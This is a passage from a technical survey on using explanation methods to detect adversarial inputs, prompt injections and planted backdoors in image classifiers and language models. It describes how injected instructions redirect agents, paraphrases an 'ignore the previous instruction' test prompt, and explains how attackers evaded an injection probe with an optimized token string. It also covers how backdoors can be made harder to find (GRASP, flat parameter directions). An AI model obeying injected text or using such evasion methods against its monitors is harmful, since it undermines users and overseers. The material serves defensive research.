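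Researchers have tried to make explanations harder to manipulate. Some add a penalty during training so that gradients change less from one image to a similar one, and others improve the sampling in LIME and SHAP. These methods can help, but they do not guarantee that an explanation will stay the same. Anani and colleagues obtain a guarantee for individual pixels in four steps:

1. Choose a percentage $K$, and mark each pixel as important if its attribution is in the top $K$% and as unimportant otherwise.
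2. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image, and repeat the marking for 100 noisy copies.
3. Certify a pixel as important or unimportant if it gets the same mark with a probability above a threshold $\tau$. The calculation allows for the limited number of copies.
4. Leave all other pixels uncertified.

The marks of the certified pixels then stay the same for any change to the image whose length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is less than

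$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With their usual settings of $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is 0.10. Because the guarantee is based on random samples, it holds with 99.9% confidence.

They applied this procedure to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. For attributions computed on the input pixels, the plain gradient and integrated gradients left almost every pixel uncertified. LRP and RISE did much better. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and averages the effects on the output. Attributions computed in the last layer were more stable for all the methods, but they were not always informative. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, the plain gradient produced nearly the same grid pattern regardless of the image.

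The guarantee covers only very small changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and altering each by 0.01, the limit in Carlini's attack, produces a change with a Euclidean length of 3.9. This is almost 40 times the certified radius of 0.10, if both use a scale from 0 to 1.

Certification also works against these detectors, which need the attribution to change when somebody tampers with the image. Within the certified radius, the certified pixels keep their marks even if the classifier's answer changes. A certified heatmap can therefore protect a person from a manipulated explanation, but for the smallest attacks it removes the signal that a detector such as ML-LOO looks for.

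### Newer detectors and defences

In some recent work, explanations are used to interpret a detector's alarms but play no part in raising them. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector that looks for signs of tampering in the image itself, mainly in its frequency and gradient features. The detector can be a fairly simple model, such as a combination of decision trees, and its input can be reduced to 37 numbers. The paper uses SHAP to explain why the detector flagged an image, which could help a person review it.

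*Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) uses LIME to change the classifier. The method identifies features that are irrelevant, unstable or too sensitive, and reduces their influence by masking them, penalising large gradients and training on adversarial examples. If it works, fewer attacks succeed, so detecting them afterwards matters less. Training on adversarial examples is already a common defence, so a fair test has to measure how much the attributions add to it.

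*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) goes beyond certifying that an explanation is stable by guaranteeing a detection rate for the features an attacker has altered. It is designed for classifiers that take a vote over many copies of an input, each with a random part of the features removed. The main tests were on text, using 10,000 copies with 80% of the features removed from each, but the method also applies to adversarial patches on images. Computing the explanation adds less than half a second once the classifier has processed all the copies. The guaranteed detection rate rises when the explanation lists more features as important, though a person then has more to check, and it falls as the attacker changes more of the input.

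## Detecting tampered text from its explanations

Some attacks on text classifiers misspell words, and a spelling checker catches most of these. Others replace words with near-synonyms, which spelling and grammar checks miss because the text is still correctly spelled and grammatical. A reader is also unlikely to notice, because the meaning barely changes.

The swap still has to change the classifier's answer, and attackers usually replace as few words as possible, so each replaced word must shift the output a lot. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022), Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues used these large shifts to detect altered texts with a form of leave-one-out, much as Yang and colleagues had done with pixels.

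### The word-level differential reaction

The method replaces one word $x_i$ with a token that stands for an unknown word and runs the classifier again. The word-level differential reaction (WDR) is the lead that the originally predicted class still has:

$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i, f) = f(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} f(x \setminus x_i)_y$$

Here $f$ gives the logits, $x \setminus x_i$ is the text without the word $x_i$, and $y^*$ is the class the classifier predicted for the full text. A negative score means that removing the word changes the predicted class. Because the formula uses logits, it avoids the softmax effect that shrinks leave-one-out scores for confident predictions.

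Mosca and colleagues illustrate the score with a film review that begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen". The classifier correctly labelled it negative, but labelled it positive after an attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly". The table shows how far the predicted class leads after a word is removed from each version.

| Word removed from the original | Lead of "negative" | Word removed from the altered version | Lead of "positive" |
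|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | none | 4.02 |
| worst | 3.43 | tough | −3.64 |
| sick | 6.76 | silly | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | absolutely | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | realized | 2.43 |

Removing "worst" from the original review halves the predicted class's lead, but the prediction stays negative because the rest of the review is negative too. Removing "tough" from the altered version changes the prediction back to negative. Even "absolutely", which the attacker didn't change, matters far more in the altered version than in the original. The false prediction has so little support that almost any change to the text weakens it.

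To train a detector, Mosca and colleagues made one altered version of each text and computed the scores for every word in both versions. They sorted each text's scores by size and added zeros so that all the lists had the same length. They then trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to distinguish the lists of original texts from those of altered texts. Sorting discards the words and their positions, so the detector cannot memorise suspicious words. The detector can also work with a different classifier or number of classes.

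The researchers applied SHAP to the detector and found that the first three scores in the sorted list had the most influence, which fits attacks that need to replace only two or three words.

### Results on long and short texts

The main comparison was with frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), which Mozes and colleagues introduced in 2021. Attackers often replace words with rarer synonyms, so FGWS replaces rare words with more common synonyms and checks how much the classifier's confidence falls.

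Mosca and colleagues trained their detector on 3,000 IMDb film reviews, half of them altered by an attack called PWWS that targeted DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They then tested the detector on other classifiers, texts and attacks without retraining it. Recall is the share of altered texts that a detector catches, and F1 is averaged over altered and unaltered texts. All scores are in percent.

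| Classifier | Texts | Attack | WDR: F1 | WDR: recall | FGWS: F1 | FGWS: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | IMDb | PWWS | 92.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 |
| BERT | IMDb | PWWS | 92.4 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 82.7 |
| LSTM | IMDb | PWWS | 84.1 | 86.8 | 80.0 | 69.6 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | BAE | 88.0 | 96.3 | 65.6 | 50.2 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | PWWS | 93.1 | 96.1 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
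| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 74.1 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 67.8 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | IGA | 70.4 | 90.2 | 68.1 | 55.2 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 68.5 | 82.2 | 29.4 | 18.5 |

The gap is widest for BAE, an attack that uses a language model to choose replacement words that fit the context. These words need not be rare, which probably explains why FGWS misses so many of them. WDR can still detect them because they have to change the model's answer.

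WDR did much worse on the short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. It still caught most of the altered ones but, judging by its scores, it also flagged between a third and a half of the unaltered ones. A short text may contain only one or two words that decide its class. Removing "dull" from "a dull film" leaves nothing to support a negative label, so an original word looks just like a planted one. In a long review, other words usually support the same label. The training data may also explain part of the drop, since Mosca and colleagues never trained a detector on short reviews.

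False alarms are a problem for long texts too. In a test on IMDb, the detector caught 95.2% of altered reviews and wrongly flagged 10.5% of unaltered ones. A more cautious threshold raised these figures to 98.4% and 17.7%. The method is also slow, like other forms of leave-one-out, because a 200-word review takes 200 extra runs.

### TextShield

Gradients can score every word with much less computation. *TextShield* (2023), by Shen, Zhang and colleagues, computes word importance in four ways: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network. For each method, an LSTM uses the importance scores to predict whether the text was altered, and a small network combines the four predictions. Detection took about 60 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 20 to 30 for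 BERT's own prediction. Unlike WDR, TextShield needs white-box access.

Shen and colleagues report better results for their detector, TextShield, than for WDR in almost every test. With BERT as the target and PWWS as the attack, they report F1 scores of 92.7% on IMDb and 92.2% on AG News for TextShield, against 89.2% and 90.1% for WDR. But Mosca and colleagues had reported 92.4% and 92.5% for WDR with the same classifier, datasets and attack, which would leave almost no difference. The two teams used different test samples and training procedures, and Shen and colleagues made their task harder by leaving the tested attack out of the training data. TextShield's clearest advantage is therefore its speed.

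TextShield also tries to repair the text. If its detector flags an input, TextShield replaces the most important words with their most common synonyms and classifies the result. This raised BERT's accuracy on IMDb reviews altered by PWWS from 40.7% to 88.6%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.3% to 88.3%.

Attacks that rewrite whole sentences are harder to detect. TextShield's F1 on two such attacks was between 76.9% and 81.4%, and WDR's was lower. Neither team tested an attacker who knew about the detector. Mosca and colleagues think such an attacker might spread the change over many words so no single word has a suspicious influence.

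### Instructions hidden in a prompt

Attackers can also target language models that follow instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, they put an instruction into an email, web page or other document that the model will read while working for a user, and the model may follow it instead of the user's instruction. The inserted words can be ordinary, so detectors look for signs inside the model that it is responding to the wrong part of the prompt.

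In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) looked for these signs in the model's attention heads. An attention head gives each earlier token (a word or part of a word) a weight, which controls how much information the head takes from that token. The weights are only a rough attribution, because the output need not depend on all the information a head takes in. Hung and colleagues found that during an injection, some heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one.

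To find these heads, they took 30 random sentences and made a second version of each with an added command to ignore the previous instruction. They kept a head only if

$$\mu_N - 4\sigma_N > \mu_A + 4\sigma_A$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its attention to the original instruction, for normal ($N$) and attacked ($A$) prompts. In Llama 3 8B, only 0.3% of the heads passed. The detector averages the attention that these heads pay to the instruction, measured from the last token of the prompt, and raises an alarm if this focus score is too low. The model computes the attention weights anyway, so the check adds very little work.

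The AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for five models on two collections of short prompts. Hung and colleagues argued that the same heads would work on other data without being selected again.

Attention Tracker was much less accurate on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or banking software. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested it on the same five models and got an average AUROC of 0.97 on short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the output of an agent's tools. These outputs are long and structured, and the focus scores of clean and attacked cases largely overlapped. In one model, about 42% of the heads paid more attention to the user's instruction during an attack, whereas Attention Tracker relies on that attention falling.

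Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, uses every head and gives it the weight

$$w = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_N}{(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_N^2) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the weights stable. A head counts for more if its average changes a lot during attacks and varies little otherwise, and the change can go in either direction. After training on AgentDojo, AttnDA reached 0.94 there, while Attention Tracker reached 0.62 with heads selected on the same data. When AttnDA learned from other datasets, it scored no more than 0.65 on AgentDojo. The whole AgentDojo sample contained only 51 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the detector evidently needs examples from the setting in which it will run.

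Other designs keep more of the attention pattern. *AlignSentinel* (2026) trains a classifier on the full attention maps and adds a separate class for harmless instructions that agree with the model's task. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) uses attention from the first few tokens of the response. Such a detector can work only after the model has started to answer, so the operator has to hold back any action until the check finishes.

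### Detectors with their own wrong cues

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input, the list of numbers that represents the text at some layer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to estimate the probability that an agent has just read a prompt injection. Each probe is a logistic regression, as in ML-LOO, on the hidden state just before the agent responds. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, report that such probes reach an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 and that Anthropic uses injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

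Kale and Vishwanath found that a probe's high score on the usual test proves little. They trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It scored 0.91 to 0.98 without any access to the model. The normal cases in the test came from other moments in attacked conversations, so they differed from the attacks in position and length as well as in content. The probes could therefore learn a spurious cue, as can the classifiers they are supposed to protect.

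A fairer test compares each attack with the same point in a conversation without the injection. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these clean cases across six models. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. When Kale and Vishwanath added both kinds of examples to the training data and fitted the probe differently, the figures fell to 17% and 11%. These results are for applications that the probe had seen in training. In new applications, the new probe raised even fewer false alarms but caught only 58% of injections written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard one.

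They also trained a simple text classifier, based on word counts, on the same improved data. When they set the threshold using normal traffic from the new applications, the classifier caught 87% of the attacks there that had fooled the agent, and the probe caught 74%. When they kept the threshold from the training applications, the classifier caught 38% and the probe 82%. The probe's reading of the model's internals was therefore useful mainly when the threshold had to carry over to a new setting.

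### Attempted and successful injections

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) measures detection of successful and failed attacks separately, because an injection does harm only if the model follows it. Gupta and Tembey used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two models. They tested five detectors, including Attention Tracker, Dong and colleagues' probe, and PIShield, a linear classifier that reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for three of the five detectors.

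| Detector | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield was best at finding attacks that the model had already resisted. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and refuse, while Attention Tracker measures whether the injected text is influencing the response. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain why Dong and colleagues' probe, which also learned to detect the presence of an injection, did better on successful attacks. Differences in wording or length might account for some of the pattern.

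Attention Tracker's good result here is consistent with its failure on AgentDojo, because Gupta and Tembey's prompts clearly separated the task from the external content, and agent conversations often don't.

A detector may be better at telling successful attacks from failed ones if it is trained directly on that outcome. In *BASIS* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), a probe that detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 reached only 0.707 on this task. A second probe, trained on whether the attack succeeded, averaged 0.953.

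### Attackers who adapt

Some tests used attacks that were optimized to fool the model but not to evade the detector. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues applied Attention Tracker to Gemma 2 9B and used automatic searches to find effective injections. Attention Tracker caught 87% of the attacks from one search method and 69% from another, with 10% false alarms. ShieldGemma, a separate classifier that reads only the text, had high detection rates and no false alarms.

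A harder test gives the attacker access to the detector. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a probe on one layer of Qwen3-4B that caught every injection in the test at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts. The researchers then used the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that lowered the probe's score while the model kept following the injected instruction. With this string added, the probe caught only 47.5% of the attacks.

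The string lowered an ordinary text classifier's detection rate only from 62.5% to 60%. The classifier had been the weaker detector, but it did better than the probe once the attacker had adapted to the probe. Running both might therefore help, but this attack targeted only the probe.

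## Searching a model for planted triggers

A downloaded model may contain a backdoor whose trigger the user doesn't know. Explanation methods can help with three separate tasks:

- recovering the trigger, so that a person can say what it is
- deciding whether the model has a backdoor
- flagging an input that activates a backdoor while the model is in use

A tool can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. A scanner may detect a backdoor without showing the trigger, and a filter may block a picture without showing which part of it was dangerous. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), a competition with backdoors designed to be hard to find, also had separate tasks for detection and trigger reconstruction.

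### Why ordinary test data cannot show the trigger

Suppose the trigger is a green star, and a clean model and a backdoored one give the same output for every picture without a star. Leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP use only a model's outputs, so they produce the same explanations for both models as long as no star appears in the pictures or their altered copies. Gradients are the same too, because they measure how the output changes when a picture changes very slightly. Collecting more pictures doesn't help unless some contain the trigger.

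Planting a backdoor usually changes the model's other outputs slightly. Comparing the model with clean ones may reveal these changes, but it doesn't show what the trigger looks like. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore concentrates on feature synthesis, which can produce features that are missing from the user's data.

### Twelve planted triggers

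Casper and colleagues planted twelve backdoors in a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They chose triggers that most people would recognise, to test how well explanation methods help people find them. The success rate in the table is the share of triggered images that the model put in the attacker's chosen class.

| Type | What activates the backdoor | Triggers | Success rate |
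|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted anywhere in the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in a certain texture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is really in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

For each patch or style, the researchers altered and relabelled one training image in 3,000. For the natural features, they only changed the labels of photographs that already contained the object, about one in 1,500. The model learned, for example, to label photographs with a fork as "cicada". Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any image, and the other half only on one class. The green star, for instance, made the model label wallets as orangutans but was not meant to affect its labels for other objects. Accuracy on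 clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, which a user without the original model would be unlikely to notice.

Before testing feature synthesis, Casper and colleagues used 16 attribution methods to compute heatmaps for 100 images that already contained a patch trigger. An auditor would not have such images. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and a mask marking the patch. Their baseline was an edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness and does not use the model. Only occlusion consistently beat the baseline on both networks tested. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did somewhat better than the baseline on average, while the remaining ten, including integrated gradients and LRP, did not.

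The measure is strict because a heatmap must cover the whole patch to score well. The patch filled about 8% of the image. A heatmap that highlighted a quarter of the patch's pixels and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48, even though it would show a person where the trigger is. Occlusion hides whole blocks of pixels, so it produces solid areas that match the mask. The result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to see a trigger clearly in a heatmap, and heatmaps have also done poorly in other tests on backdoored models.

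### Building the trigger from scratch

The main experiment compared nine feature-synthesis methods, none of which received any images with the triggers. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates a neuron. These versions used either the output neuron for the target class or a neuron inside the network, and they represented the image in different ways. TABOR, a method from backdoor research, looks for a pattern and a small region where pasting it changes the prediction. Another method optimises an adversarial patch pixel by pixel.

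The remaining three methods build on robust feature-level adversaries, which Casper and other colleagues had introduced in 2021. The idea is to let an image generator draw the patch. Instead of adjusting pixels, the method adjusts the generator's internal activations $z$ by an amount $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[J\big(x \oplus t(G(z+\delta)),\, c\big)\Big] + R(\delta)$$

Here $G(z+\delta)$ is the patch, $t$ is a random transformation such as resizing, and $\oplus$ pastes the patch into a photograph $x$. $J$ is the classifier's loss for the target class $c$, and $R$ keeps the patch from becoming too unnatural. The generator has learned to draw objects and textures, so its patches are more likely to look like something recognisable than patches made by choosing pixels freely. Averaging over photographs and transformations favours patches that work in many settings. A new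 variant retrains the generator itself so that it can quickly produce many different patches.

Even these patches can be hard to describe, so Casper and colleagues also developed a search for real pictures that have the same effect. Their method, SNAFUE, works in four steps:

1. Make ten synthetic patches for the target class with the method above.
2. Run them and about 265,000 small natural pictures through the classifier, and record the activations just before the output layer.
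3. Select the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of the synthetic patches, leaving out any that the classifier already associates with the target class.
4. Paste these into 50 test photographs and keep the ten that raise the target class's probability most.

SNAFUE can also find faults that nobody planted. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, it showed that pasting a cat onto an envelope could change the answer to "carton", and that pasting young children onto a tandem bicycle could change it to "tricycle". It was much less successful when the classes had little in common. When the researchers tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic objects, only one of 1,000 natural pictures fooled it on at least half of the test photographs.

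To compare the methods, Casper and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw results from a different method, and the tenth saw results from all nine. For each backdoor, participants looked at the method's ten best images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Participants averaged less than 50% correct with every method. The three methods based on robust feature-level adversaries did best, together with one version of feature visualisation for the output neuron. TABOR and the two feature visualisations that represented images as combinations of waves did worst. Visualising neurons inside the network was less useful than visualising the output, perhaps because many neurons together detect a trigger. The group that saw the output of all the methods got 49% right, slightly more than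 any other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. If participants in this group guessed whenever they did not recognise a trigger, they recognised about 42% of the triggers.

No method helped people find the style triggers. A style affects the whole image, so a method that draws a small patch is unlikely to reproduce it. However, the feature visualisations could fill the whole image, and the researchers had relaxed TABOR's size limit for styles, so patch size cannot be the only reason for the failure.

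The test was easier than a real audit. The methods were given the target class and, for some triggers, also the class that the trigger worked on. An auditor would have to consider 1,000 possible targets, or 999,000 pairs of classes. The participants also had a list containing the right answer, which makes it much easier to interpret a blurred image. Casper and colleagues also point out that models tend to learn planted triggers particularly strongly, so accidental faults may be harder to find.

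### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became the basis of a competition, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Entrants had to beat the 49% mark with a new method, and could also try to identify four secret natural triggers in the same network. The organisers revealed the target classes of these triggers but not the triggers themselves.

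Yun and colleagues set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the retrained generator. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page ranks Moore and colleagues' FEUD second, Nicolson's TextCAVs third, and Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation fourth. FEUD optimises a patch, uses one model to describe it, and then gives the patch and description to an image generator to make the patch more realistic.

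*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives FEUD's results for individual triggers. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose the right trigger.

| Patch | Correct | Style | Correct | Natural feature | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 82 | Jaguar | 13 | Fork | 85 |
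| Clownfish | 92 | Elephant skin | 5 | Apple | 3 |
| Green star | 45 | Jellybeans | 27 | Sandwich | 88 |
| Strawberry | 17 | Wood grain | 5 | Donut | 76 |
| Average | 59 | Average | 12.5 | Average | 63 |

The average over all twelve triggers is 45%, so even the second-best entry fell short of the earlier mark. Most people recognised five of the triggers, but very few recognised most of the others. The average for the styles is exactly what guessing would give, and the result for the apple was well below that. FEUD described the apple as a blue and green object in someone's hands, which evidently led people to choose a wrong option, so a convincing picture can mislead an auditor more than an obviously meaningless one.

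The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Nicolson identified all four, as did Yun and colleagues. The Prototype Generation team and Moore and colleagues each found three, and an entrant who used SNAFUE found only the spoon. These entrants had no list of options, but they could combine their tools with their own judgement.

TextCAVs finds triggers by testing words instead of generating images. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, and learns a linear map from that space to the classifier's activations. Any word, such as "carrot", then gives a direction $v$ in the activations, like the directions that the ClArC methods use to repair wrong cues. The method computes how sensitive the target class's score is to movement along $v$, which is the quantity that RR-ClArC penalises. It does the same for an ordinary ImageNet classifier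 and ranks words by the difference between the two models. For example, "carrot" should raise the score for "drum" only in the backdoored model, while a word that describes ordinary drums should raise it in both.

RFLA-Gen2 also compares the suspect model with a clean one, so both entries that found all four secret triggers used a clean reference model. This may have helped them filter out the normal features of the target class. Tagade and Rumbelow report that those features tended to hide the triggers in their images. A clean ImageNet model is easy to get, but a company that buys a specialised classifier may have nothing to compare it with.

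### Deciding whether a model has a backdoor

Many users would be satisfied with a reliable warning that a model has a backdoor, even if they never learned what the trigger was. TrojAI teams worked mainly on detecting backdoors in this sense. Evaluators supplied collections of clean and backdoored models, and the teams submitted detectors that then ran on unseen models.

One approach is to train a second classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their attributions. The analyst trains it on attributions computed for the same kind of inputs on many models already known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.99 for such a detector on models that recognise malicious PDF files. A PDF detector's input is a list of features with fixed meanings, so attributions from different models are easy to compare. Comparison is harder for photographs, where the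 same pixel can show a wheel in one picture and the sky in another.

A similar method worked well on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The agents moved around a small world and had to avoid lava. Researchers at SRI International measured how small changes in what each agent observed affected its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In one example, lava in a clean agent's view counted against moving towards it, but in a backdoored agent's view it did not. The detector's AUROC was 0.99, and 0.98 in new, randomised environments without any adjustment. It used only ordinary observations, so it could find traces of the backdoor in normal behaviour without needing a trigger.

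Such traces are harder to recognise when the models differ from one another. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) describes an earlier detector of this type for image classifiers. It performed best on collections of models with similar architectures and triggers, and worse on more varied collections. A high AUROC from one TrojAI round is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a model from an unknown source.

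Reese and colleagues also note that the attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline, especially with integrated gradients. They add that the approach may not suit object detection or segmentation (dividing an image into regions), because triggers in those tasks usually don't produce clear anomalies in the attributions.

TrojAI's most successful approach overall was trigger inversion, which is closely related to feature synthesis. A common version searches, for each class $c$, for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that solve

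$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x J\big((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta,\; c\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term makes the model assign every image $x$ to class $c$ when the pattern covers the masked pixels, and the second keeps the mask small. Some pattern will work for almost any class if the mask is large enough, but a planted trigger lets a much smaller mask work. If nine classes need masks of about 400 pixels and the tenth needs only 30, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor. The recovered pattern doesn't have to look like the real trigger, so a method can be good at detecting backdoors even if it would be useless to the participants in Casper and colleagues' study.

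A team led by Purdue University used trigger inversion to achieve AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00 in twelve rounds covering images, text and object detection. Another team's results ranged from 0.61 to 0.95, so performance depends heavily on the implementation. The search is also slow. In one object detection round, detectors had ten minutes per model, but adapted versions of existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. The Purdue team reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising classes and regions.

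Many of the false alarms come from clean models that have learned strong shortcuts by themselves, since a search for small patterns finds these too. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray compares the neurons that the recovered pattern affects with those that normally separate the two classes. If the two sets of neurons largely match, it treats the pattern as natural. This improved one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 percent. However, a natural shortcut can be just as useful to an attacker as a planted one, so an auditor might want to report it anyway.

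An attacker can also make the trigger harder to find. Gradient searches work partly because a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around inputs with the trigger, so a nearly correct pattern still has an effect and guides the search towards the right one. Researchers in the programme built GRASP, an attack that evaded gradient-based inversion by making the backdoor respond only to a more exact trigger.

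Triggers that work only some of the time were another problem. In a language model round, four detectors had perfect scores on models whose triggers almost always worked. On a small set of 12 models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier question-answering round, less reliable triggers lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

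For large language models, the Purdue team looked for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Their method, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model continues it the same way after many different prompts. Its average AUROC on 125 models was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from trigger searches. BAIT relies on the attacker having trained the model to produce a fixed text. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

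### Flagging an input that activates a backdoor

A user who cannot rule out a backdoor can still check inputs as they arrive. This has an advantage over searching the model, because a successful attack must include the trigger in the input. *MISA* (2021) describes a detector that learns from clean inputs what attributions normally look like, then flags inputs whose attributions fall outside the usual range. The detector needs no examples of the trigger and no other models for comparison.

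If examples of the trigger are available, a linear probe on the model's hidden states may be enough to detect it. TrojAI evaluators trained such probes on 40 language models. The best layer's AUROC had a median of 0.993 across the backdoors. It averaged 0.998 when the planted response always came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. But someone who has enough examples to train a probe already knows the trigger. The evaluators also looked for a trigger among the features of a sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels to break activations down into simpler components. They could not show that any feature represented the trigger.

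Mechanistic anomaly detection is a more general version of the task. It aims to detect when a model produces an output through an internal process unlike those it uses on a trusted set of inputs, even if the output looks fine. It does not require understanding the process. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) adapts influence functions to test whether any trusted input relies on the same parts of the model as the new input.

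The method changes the model's parameters slightly, many times, and watches how the losses respond:

1. Split the trusted inputs into two sets, one to guide the changes and one for comparison.
2. Start from the trained parameters $w^*$ and take a long series of small, partly random steps. Each step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

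3. After each step, record the loss on every comparison input and on the new input. Use the original model's own prediction as the label, since nobody knows the right answer for the new input.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each comparison input.
5. Combine the correlations into a score, for example by averaging them, and flag the input if the score is low.

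In the formula, $L_B$ is the loss on a batch of $m$ inputs drawn from the $n$ guiding inputs, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The gradient term keeps the model working on trusted inputs, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the parameters are pulled back towards $w^*$. $\beta$ controls the weight of the trusted loss, and $\epsilon$ controls the step size.

Suppose the loss on a trusted picture of an aeroplane is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 after each of four steps. If the losses on a new picture are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the correlation is 1, and the model probably recognises both pictures in the same way. If the new picture's losses are instead 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the correlation is 0. The model may still have answered "aeroplane", but the changes that affected its recognition of the trusted picture had no consistent effect on its recognition of the new one.

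### The argument from flat directions

Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain the low correlation by where a backdoor is likely to sit among the model's parameters. For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs $z$ and $z'$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell(z), \ell(z')\big] \approx \nabla \ell(z)^{\top}(\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\nabla \ell(z') = \sum_i \frac{g_i\, g'_i}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

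where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss, and $\lambda_i$ is its curvature in direction $i$. The numbers $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the components of the two gradients in that direction. In a sharp direction, where $\lambda_i$ is large, changing the parameters quickly damages the model's performance on trusted inputs. In a flat direction it makes almost no difference.

The model's behavior on normal inputs depends mainly on sharp directions. An attacker wants to preserve that behavior, so the backdoor should mostly use flat directions. If the two gradients have no direction in common, every product $g_i g'_i$ is zero, and so is the covariance. For example, gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have zero covariance whatever the curvatures are.

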